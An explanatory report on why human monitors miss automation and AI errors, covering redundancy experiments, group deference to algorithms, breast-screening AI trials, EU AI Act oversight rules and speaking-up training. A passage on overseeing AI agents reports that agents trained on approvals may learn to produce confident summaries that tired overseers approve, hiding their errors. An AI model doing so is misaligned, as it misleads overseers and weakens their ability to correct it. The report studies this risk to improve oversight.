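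An earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) did include failures. According to Cymek and colleagues, people with partners again checked less, which made them more likely to miss a failure. But people working alone performed so close to the maximum that a pair had almost no room to do better.

### When each monitor expects individual feedback

In Cheng's model, people relax because they suffer only for joint failures, so a colleague's presence should matter less if each person also has to answer for their own misses. Cymek tested a similar idea in two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Some participants worked alone. Others worked with a partner and expected either that the researchers would evaluate only the pair or that they would get feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

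Participants who expected only a joint evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even combined, two partners' results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person.

Whether a 25% loss wipes out the advantage of a pair depends on how good one person would be alone. If a person working alone finds a share *s* of the failures and each partner independently finds 0.75*s*, the pair finds

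1 − (1 − 0.75s)²

With this much loafing, two partners find more failures than one person working alone only if that person would find fewer than 8/9 of them, or about 89%. If one person would find 80% alone, the two partners would find 84%, but if one person would find 95%, the partners would find only 92%. The same proportional loss of effort therefore does more harm when people are already good at the task, as professional monitors presumably are.

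Researchers can easily promise feedback in a laboratory because they know exactly when the automation failed. Employers seldom know what their monitors have missed, because real failures are rare and many have no visible consequences. They could record whether people carry out their checks, but a person can complete a check without paying attention.

### Checking what somebody else has already checked

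In all these experiments the partners worked at the same time, but in many workplaces one person checks something and another checks it again afterwards. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with people who inspected the quality of chemical products. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, summarises the results. The second person could see how well the first had done. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

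The second person may have been careless as much because defects were rare as because he had a partner. Suppose one product in 20 is defective and the first person catches 99% of the defects. Someone working alone could find about one defect in every 20 products, but the second person could find only one in every 2,000. After hundreds of faultless products, he has good reason to expect another. He might become just as careless working alone if defects were equally rare.

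*Lean back or lean in?* describes a similar experiment with a robot as the first inspector. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards on which an industrial robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete on the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects on the last 80.

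The students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five defects, while those working alone found 4.23. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence is not strong. Over the first 240 boards, both groups searched about the same area for about the same time. The students with the robot may have kept moving the square over the boards without taking in what it revealed. If so, a record of their checks would not have shown the problem.

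The rarity of defects may again be the explanation. The students working alone found defects throughout the experiment, since about a quarter of the boards had at least one. The others searched 240 boards without finding anything that the robot had missed. To separate the effect of a partner from that of rarity, the researchers would have needed a group who worked alone on boards with equally few defects. Partners also do not reduce performance in every shared task. In a 2020 experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls and found no measurable drop in performance with either a human or a robot partner.

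Adding a person to the robot was worthwhile even though the students working with it were less attentive. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found an average of 3.30 of the 5 it missed. If they left its correct marks in place, the total comes to 94.3, or 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. Had the students with the robot been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been 95.2, so through inattention they missed about one more defect in 96. That may be acceptable when inspecting circuit boards, but a single missed error can be fatal in a cockpit.

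If the second inspector could not see the first inspector's results, he would come across as many defects as the first did, which should keep him in practice. He also would not know that the first had missed almost nothing. But he would spend most of his effort finding the same defects again.

A recent experiment supports keeping the checks separate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions had no detectable effect. The experiment compared two ways of working in pairs, so it did not measure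 how much better either would be than one person alone.

None of these experiments varied the partners' rank, but rank could plausibly add to the loss of effort. If people loaf more when they think their partner is good at the task, a first officer who assumes his captain is more competent may check less carefully. That would make him less likely to detect an error, even if he were willing to speak up.

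### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi aircraft. All 26 people on board the helicopters died. The crew of an American radar aircraft was watching the area and did not stop the attack.

Both fighter pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. Carroll (2004) reports in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The second pilot had confirmed the number of helicopters but not whose they were, so the pilots had made at most one identification between them. If a pilot wrongly identifies a helicopter 10% of the time, two independent identifications will both be wrong 1% of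 the time. With only one identification, the chance of error would stay at 10%, or rise if the first pilot looked less carefully because he was counting on a second opinion.

The second pilot did not say that he had not identified the helicopters. Fear of a superior is a poor explanation, because he outranked the other pilot, although the other pilot was leading the flight. He may have thought he had said enough. A procedure that required each pilot to name the type of helicopter he saw, or to say that he could not tell, would have revealed that the second pilot had not identified them.

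Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied the shootdown for his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), found that several members of the radar aircraft's crew shared responsibility for keeping track of the helicopters, but it was not clear that any one of them had to warn the fighters. Each could reasonably believe that the helicopters were somebody else's job, whereas people in the laboratory experiments knew that checking the machine was partly their job and did less of it. Individual feedback would not have solved the crew's problem, because nobody can judge how well a person did a task until it is clear whose task it was.

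The crew not only divided its work poorly but also had poor information, because the helicopters sometimes faded from radar as they flew among the mountains. More people watching the same screens could not have restored the missing signals. One person with a clear duty to track the helicopters would have had more reason to notice they had disappeared and to ask where they were before the fighters fired.

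## What is known about teams that oversee AI systems?

In most experiments on shared monitoring, the partners never had to agree on anything, but teams that use AI advice usually do. The members of a hiring committee, for example, see the same recommendation and have to settle on one answer, so they can either correct or reinforce one another's trust in the machine.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that many US states have used. Ninety-three worked alone, and the other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Each group discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone chose the same prediction. Group members appeared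 under animal avatars, and none outranked the others.

| | Working alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups deferred to the COMPAS algorithm significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the algorithm was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, so deferring more raises overall accuracy only if the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases, so groups gained almost nothing overall. With an algorithm that was right 90% of the time, the same behavior would make groups about 10 points more accurate than individuals. They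 would still catch fewer of its errors, which is a serious drawback if that is their job.

The chat logs show that some groups used the algorithm to settle disagreements, which may be one reason for the deference. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A rough calculation shows that this habit could explain most of the difference. It assumes that each member privately follows wrong advice 53% of the time, as people working alone did, that pairs who disagree go with the algorithm, and that groups of three go with their majority. Pairs would then follow wrong advice 78% of the time and groups of three 54%, which averages 65% across the study's 43 pairs and 49 groups of three. The same calculation for correct advice gives 77%. Both results are close to the groups' actual rates, even though the calculation assumes that discussion doesn't increase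 anyone's trust in the algorithm. It also treats all cases as equally difficult and the members as independent, so comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a better test.

The captain settles disagreements in a cockpit, but a group of equals can end up deferring to the machine to settle theirs, without anyone having decided to do so.

### Teams that were harder to mislead

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with logic puzzles. Forty-six students first answered each puzzle alone. Twenty-two then saw a simulated chatbot's advice and gave a final answer, while the others worked in teams of four that gave a joint answer. Some teams discussed the puzzle before seeing the advice, and others only afterwards. The chatbot was right on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong on six of the remaining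 ten.

Individuals got 69% of their final answers right, about the same as the chatbot's 68%. Teams that saw the chatbot's advice before talking got 79% right, and teams that talked first got 75%. Team members were also less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer because of wrong advice. No team member outranked another, and the researchers did not study whether leaders emerged.

The sample was six teams according to the text, but the statistics fit seven, of which three saw the advice first and four talked first. With so few teams, the gap between 79% and 75% is no evidence about which order works better, especially since the teams that saw the advice first had two minutes to discuss it and the others had one.

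Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers helped most, but their own error counts make this doubtful. In the teams that talked first, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32 out of 76 answers. After these teams saw the chatbot's advice and talked again, errors fell to 19.

The two experiments differ in three ways that could explain their opposite results. A team member who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove that a particular defendant will reoffend. The students also answered before they saw any advice, whereas Chiang and colleagues showed the prediction together with the case. Finally, the recidivism study counted every match with a wrong prediction, even by people who would have made the same mistake unaided, while the puzzle study counted only correct answers that people abandoned.

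*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers some support for early commitment. It compares AI advice with a method in which people and the AI judge a case independently and a rule then combines their answers, and it reports that the second method was more accurate. That method keeps the AI from influencing the person, but it gives the person no chance to explain why the AI is wrong.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams made decisions with the help of an algorithm. The researchers think teamwork may have contributed to the tool's success. But they had no individuals to compare with the teams, so their only evidence for this is preliminary and comes from day-to-day changes in team size.

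### Experiments with seniors and juniors

Researchers have studied rank in groups that use AI, but with the AI in a different role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 Korean participants in 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior had a reason to agree with the seniors because they would later rate the junior's cooperation and contributions, and their ratings affected the rewards. In one condition, a chatbot posted a counterargument after every eight messages.

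*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses similar roles to study whether a chatbot's counterarguments or mediation affect how safe and satisfied the junior member feels. In both experiments, the AI intervenes in an argument between people, and the group is not responsible for catching the AI's errors. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, by Chiang, Lu and colleagues, is closer to AI oversight because it adds an artificial critic to groups that receive AI advice, but it studies how the groups use that advice rather than the effects of rank.

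Nobody has measured how much less likely a junior overseer is to reject a wrong AI output when a senior colleague has accepted it. A suitable experiment would show the same wrong output to juniors working alone, juniors whose peer had accepted it, and juniors whose superior had accepted it. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of rank from ordinary conformity. So far, the evidence about rank comes from cockpits and hospitals, where the junior was usually objecting to a person's decision rather than an automated system's output.

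### Breast screening

The best field evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested mixed teams of radiologists and AI on hundreds of thousands of women. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each read every mammogram and judge whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third radiologist or a consensus meeting decides.

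Arbitration removes much of the social difficulty of challenging a colleague. A junior radiologist who disagrees with a senior one doesn't have to interrupt or overrule anybody, because recording a different answer sends the decision to someone else. Rank can still matter in the consensus meeting, or if the second reader sees the first reader's answer.

The ScreenTrustCAD study (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Any of the three could send a case to a consensus discussion, but only radiologists could order a recall. One radiologist and the AI would together have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

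A later analysis of the same study, published in *Radiology* in 2025, shows how the radiologists treated the AI's objections.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after discussion | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Only one radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Only the AI | 4.6% | 22% |

After discussion, the radiologists recalled patients for 142 of every 1,000 mammograms that only one radiologist had flagged, and these recalls found about 5 cancers. When only the AI had flagged the mammogram, they recalled 46 per 1,000 and found about 10 cancers. The radiologists may have given a colleague's suspicion too much weight, since so few of those recalls found cancer. It is harder to judge whether they were right to reject most of the AI's flags, because many could have been obvious false alarms, and only later diagnoses can show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

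Sweden's MASAI trial gave the AI more influence. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and about nine in ten then went to one radiologist, while the riskiest tenth went to two. The radiologists saw the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They could disagree with the AI about any woman, but its score determined whether a second radiologist read her mammogram. For the riskiest 1%, the protocol was to recall the woman unless the AI's alarm was obviously false, so radiologists needed a reason to overrule the AI but not to agree with it.

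Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers and recalls in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet*. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, so they include cancers that screening missed.

| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
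| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Recalled | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1,110 (2.1%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Recalled without cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |

The AI-supported group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so nearly all the extra recalls correspond to extra cancers found. Its radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial established that AI support did not lead to unacceptably more interval cancers, but not that it reduced them, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.88 runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms.

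MASAI is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, but it can't show how well the radiologists resisted the AI's mistakes, because the sorting, the marks and the default all changed together. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) suggests that this resistance can be weak. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

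In PRAIM, a large German study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women, about 260,000 of whom had AI-supported screening. If the AI rated a mammogram highly suspicious after a radiologist had called it normal, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts, and these cases led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised one because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

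The alert works like a monitor who always speaks up, whatever the radiologist's rank. In the earlier formula, *v* is therefore close to 1 whenever the AI detects a problem. But *t* is zero because the AI cannot order a recall, so the outcome depends on whether the radiologist responds.

### The European Union's rules for overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

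Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals and employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. European data protection law has an older, similar rule. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) explains that regulators do not accept a token human review of an automated decision, and expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data.

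The original Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems on its list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and the Parliament and member states took up the proposal in 2026. Organisations therefore can't rely on the original dates and need to check the amended text.

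Legal authority removes only one obstacle to taking control. The first officer in the offshore helicopter case also had his company's instruction to take control, but he did not act on it. An employer could meet the wording of Article 26 and still reward the overseers who approve outputs fastest.

### Does "separately" mean without seeing the other answer?

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. National or EU law can waive this rule, if it considers the rule disproportionate, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most important uses of the technology.

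Under the rule, nobody can act on a match until a second person confirms it, so a junior who has doubts can block the action by staying silent and need not take control from anyone. In a cockpit, by contrast, a first officer who says nothing leaves the captain's error in place. The rule also means that the pair will reject more correct matches than one person would. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, two people judging independently will both confirm only 81% of them.

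The Act does not define "separately". The word rules out one person signing for both, and it fits poorly with a single joint decision. But the article does not require the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second. The Act's preamble says that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two people could probably meet the requirement by checking one after the other, with the second able to see that the first had already confirmed the match.

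Seeing that answer could remove much of the protection. Let *e* be the chance that a person working alone confirms a false match, and *a* the chance that the second person simply copies the first. The chance that both confirm it is

P(false match confirmed) = e × [a + (1 − a) × e]

With *e* at 20%, an invented value, the results are as follows.

| How often the second person copies the first | False matches that both confirm |
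|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| A quarter of the time | 8% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| Always | 20% |

If the first person were senior, *a* would probably be higher, though no experiment has measured by how much. Hiding the first answer would bring *a* to zero, so it would serve the rule's purpose even if the wording does not require it. In McMullan and colleagues' rail experiment, pairs who checked independently were more accurate, which also supports hiding the answer.

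Even then, the two people would not be fully independent, because both would see the machine's proposed match and a close lookalike could fool them both.

### What an overseer needs in order to intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight in more detail than the law does. Its framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. An overseer's ability to intervene depends on five further conditions. The last column of the table relates these to the earlier formula, which is not part of the framework.

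| Condition | What it involves | Step it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission and access to act | *t* |
| Skill | Knowing how to carry out the intervention | *t*, and whether it works |
| Willingness | Tolerance of risk and a sense of responsibility | *v* and *t* |
| Situation awareness | A correct understanding of what is happening | *d* |
| Coordination | A workable division of duties among overseers | *d* and *t* |

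An intervention must also be feasible, which depends on the time, effort and cost involved. For instance, a hospital might authorise a radiologist to switch off an AI system, but if doing so would stop the day's screening, he has a strong reason to leave it on.

The researchers applied the framework to four areas, including an invented but realistic hiring system that scores video interviews. The system may underrate applicants whose first language is not English, because it transcribes their speech less accurately. A hiring manager can ignore any applicant's score, but sees applicants one at a time and is responsible for filling jobs quickly. A technician can stop the system and sees results for whole groups of applicants, where unfair scoring is easier to detect. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a fairness problem.

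When the researchers wrote down the roles in the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. If the technician notices a pattern and assumes that the compliance officer is already dealing with it, the manager will go on using the scores. In their air traffic control example, an unclear division of responsibilities between controllers and supervisors poses a similar risk.

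These examples show that the framework can help people find gaps in a plan. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more AI errors, or how much each condition matters. Under the framework, reporting a concern and stopping a system both count as intervention, although the cockpit evidence suggests that people find stopping much harder. The framework also has no separate condition for rank, although rank could weaken both willingness and coordination even when every overseer has formal authority.

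Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI systems can make people harder and more expensive to motivate as overseers. If an employer pays only for errors that the overseer catches, the bonus for each error must at least cover the effort of the checks needed, on average, to find it. That is 10 checks if the AI fails one time in 10, and 1,000 checks if it fails one time in 1,000. In this simple model, the average payment per check stays the same, so any extra cost must have another source. For example, people may want compensation for waiting for a rare and uncertain reward.

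### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Even a willing overseer may lose the skill to recognise an error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is happening to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to change some software and then receive a series of requests to approve its actions. After many harmless requests, he pays less attention to what he approves. He also writes less code himself, so he gradually becomes less able to judge the agent's work.

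They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve. Its errors would then become harder to notice just as its overseers became less careful.

The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Kind of evidence |
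|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice from machines | Measured in many experiments |
| People lose skills when AI helps with their work | Measured in a few settings, with doubts about the cause |
| Overseers of agents take shortcuts | Observed among experienced programmers, and self-reported |
| Overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight | Argued from the evidence above |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Argued as a possibility |

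A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Gaube and colleagues cite, is among the best evidence for lost skill. It compared examinations that doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI in other examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors had also used AI as an aid in their own work, which differs from supervising an agent that does the work for them.

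The programmers' shortcuts are more relevant evidence. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that they checked selectively, but they may have done so from the first day. To show that overseeing makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would have to measure how many errors the same overseers catch over several months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

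Employers seldom know what their overseers have missed. Planting known errors in an agent's output would be one way to measure how often they miss errors, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. They warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to rate staff. The number of planted errors also has to be fairly large. An overseer who catches 18 out of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so a considerable loss of skill could go unnoticed.

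## Does training in speaking up change what people do?

Airlines and hospitals try to make objections more likely by teaching staff what to say. A common method is graded assertiveness, in which the speaker starts with a mild remark and becomes blunter each time a remark doesn't work. People who like to hint first can begin politely and still know what to do if the hint fails. The PACE scheme, which Canadian investigators described after the First Air crash, has four grades: probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

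### PACE with a deadline

A monitor can always think of one more thing to say, so the script needs a point at which talking must stop. In this invented example, a captain is flying an approach in cloud and should level off at 3,000 feet. He descends through that altitude at 25 feet per second, towards a hill whose top is at 2,000 feet. The first officer wants to clear the hill by 225 feet. He expects a transfer of control to take 5 seconds, and the aircraft to sink another 150 feet while he stops the descent. The time available for talking is

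(3,000 − 2,000 − 225 − 150) / 25 − 5 = 20 seconds

| Seconds | Altitude | Step | What the first officer says or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 feet | Probe | "Shouldn't we be level at 3,000?" |
| 6 | 2,850 feet | Alert | "We're below 3,000 and still descending." |
| 12 | 2,700 feet | Challenge | "We'll hit the hill. Climb now." |
| 20 | 2,500 feet | Emergency | "I have control." He adds power and pulls up. |

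If the captain levels off, the first officer can stop there. If the captain only replies that he is correcting, the 20-second deadline still applies, because the reply has not changed the aircraft's path.

A first officer who allows 10 seconds for each of the three remarks will take control at 2,250 feet. The aircraft would then sink to 1,975 feet before climbing, which is 25 feet below the top of the hill, so he would crash despite following every step. If he has less time, he should start at the challenge, and if he has almost none, he should take control at once.

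The deadline simplifies the decision because the first officer only has to check whether the aircraft is still descending when it reaches 2,500 feet, not work out whether the captain is incapacitated or just stubborn. But he has to know where the hill is and do the arithmetic before the approach begins.

### Medicine's two-challenge rule

Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, traces medicine's two-challenge rule to the army's aviation manual. The manual lets a crew member take over after two unanswered challenges, as do some airlines' two-communication rules.

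The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality teaches a milder rule in *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*. A team member whose first objection is ignored should voice the concern at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they should go to a supervisor, then further up the chain of command if necessary, and tell the whole team that they have asked for help. Anyone who discovers an essential safety breach may also halt the work immediately ("stop the line").

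The medical rule therefore mostly replaces taking over with appealing to someone else. This makes sense because a nurse cannot finish a surgeon's operation, but it works only if a supervisor arrives in time and agrees. AHRQ illustrates the rule with a care home resident who needs soft food after having a tooth out. Her aide tells the person delivering an ordinary meal that it is wrong. He disagrees, she explains, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. Neither of them has much authority over the other, and a late dinner does little harm. A trainee who objects to a consultant during a haemorrhage is challenging someone with much more authority, and a delay can seriously harm the patient.

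The medical rule also usefully requires the person being challenged to acknowledge the concern, whereas most of PACE is about what the junior says.

### From liking the course to behaving differently

Researchers often use Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels to sort the evidence on training. They ask whether people liked the course, whether they learned anything (including new attitudes), whether they behave differently, and whether the organisation gets better results. For CRM, better results mean fewer accidents or less harm to patients.

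Three reviews cover much of the research. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) examined 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) updated that review with 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined the results of 20 studies in acute hospital care.

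| Level | Aviation, 58 accounts | Several industries, 28 accounts | Acute care, 20 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Generally positive | Generally positive | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Learning | Improved | Mixed | Knowledge *d* = 1.05, attitudes *d* = 0.22 |
| Behavior | Improved | Mixed | *d* = 1.25 |
| Safety or patient outcomes | Not established | Not established | Not established |

In this table, *d* is an effect size: the difference between two averages, in standard deviations. It is not the chance of detection from the earlier formula. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 1.25 means the average trained person scores higher than about 89% of untrained people. For attitudes, the figure is only 59%.

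The large effect on behavior is encouraging, but it covers teamwork in general. A team can improve its briefings, divide its work better and still leave a senior doctor's mistake unchallenged. O'Dea and colleagues also found too little evidence to show long-term effects, and called for stronger research designs.

A course in Ireland shows how widely the levels can differ. *Excuse me* (O'Connor, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) describes 90 minutes of training in speaking up, given to 110 newly qualified doctors. The training centred on four films in which senior doctors described situations they had struggled with as juniors.

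The new doctors rated the course 4.35 out of 5. Among the 45 who took a knowledge test both before and after it, the average score rose from 44 to 64. The 46 who answered questions both times about their attitudes to speaking up to seniors showed no significant change. Attitudes did improve significantly in a comparison that included doctors who answered only once, but the trained doctors' attitudes still did not differ significantly from those of a control group.

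O'Connor and colleagues found no effect on behavior, but their test is a poor guide to whether the doctors would challenge a senior. Each doctor had to explain a surgical error to a patient or tell a woman that her father had died. The course had not covered breaking bad news, and the researchers wanted to see whether its lessons carried over to other difficult conversations. The lessons apparently did not carry over, but the doctors might still have become more willing to question a consultant.

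Any change in attitude may also fade. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that pilots' attitudes often slipped back in the years after their first course, even with refresher training. It also reports that a small group of pilots rejected CRM however instructors taught it.

### Trials that measured challenges

Several medical researchers have tested directly whether trained people object more often or more effectively. The results are mixed.

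In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthetists tools for speaking up and found that they spoke up better in simulations afterwards. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* reports that the researchers had expected much higher scores, because they had told participants they would have chances to practise speaking up. Anaesthetists get no such warning before an ordinary operation, so the improvement may be smaller there.

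Raemer and colleagues ran a stricter test with fully qualified anaesthetists, in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They randomly assigned 71 anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to attend a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated case. In the case, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave the participant a reason to object. Those who had already attended the workshop were no better at speaking up in any of the three situations than those who had not.

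The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. If 40% of untrained anaesthetists would speak up in a given situation and the workshop raised this to 60%, the researchers would miss that improvement about six times in ten with groups of 35 and 36 people.

The anaesthetists' explanations suggest why a workshop might not be enough. The obstacle they mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue itself. A script is much less useful to someone who isn't sure a drug is wrong than to someone who knows it is but can't find the words. Others mentioned stereotypes about colleagues, respect for experience and possible repercussions. Knowing the other person could make speaking up harder or easier.

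Rank only partly explains why participants stayed silent. In both experiments, they were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who supports the team from outside the sterile area. The systematic review suggests that participants undervalued the nurse's role. They may also have been embarrassed to correct someone with less power. Training that presents speaking up only as courage towards superiors would address neither possibility.

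Two more randomised trials of speaking-up training had different results. Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment*, found no overall difference in speaking-up scores between maternity nurses who had simulation training and a control group. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that anaesthetic trainees who were taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those given general teamwork training.

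The workshop in Boston was also about speaking up, so these results don't show that targeted training works and general training doesn't. Trainees may have more to learn than specialists with settled habits. The tests also differed, and a trainee who has just learned how to challenge a supervisor may recognise a simulated emergency as the moment to do it. Following people into real operations would be more informative, but researchers would need to know about every error that a participant could have challenged.

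Team training may also help people notice errors. In a randomised simulation study, *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions*, Haffner, Mahling and colleagues (2017) found that a brief CRM course made people more likely to recognise poor resuscitation. This improves detection (*d* in the earlier formula), and could reduce errors even if the course made no one more willing to confront a superior.

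### What the senior person says beforehand

Teaching juniors to speak up mainly raises the chance of a warning (*v*). Teaching leaders to invite dissent could also raise the chance that they respond (*r*). With the invented starting values used earlier, making the monitor more willing to speak up raises the chance of a correction from 0.36 to 0.46. If *r* also rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance reaches 0.59.

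Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested the effect of a leader's manner in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014). They taught 55 medical students that they must burn tissue before cutting it in a simulated keyhole operation. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon who followed either an encouraging script, which included the line "Your opinion is important," or a discouraging one, which included "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first.

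Of the 28 students with the encouraging surgeon, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 (30%) with the discouraging surgeon. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points, so the effect is large even at the low end.

The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so its results cannot separate the benefit of encouragement from the harm of discouragement. Telling students to save their questions for next time also goes beyond being unfriendly, because it instructs them not to ask. The students' decision was unusually easy because they had just learned the correct procedure and could prevent the mistake by refusing to make the cut, whereas a captain can keep descending even if the first officer stops helping.

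An experiment with a harder decision found a much smaller effect. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015, *Power and conflict*) put 34 trainees in a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who made clearly wrong decisions. The consultant was strict with some trainees and open and inclusive with others. Each trainee had four opportunities to object. The researchers scored the objections on a scale that starts at 1 for saying nothing, and the median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06).

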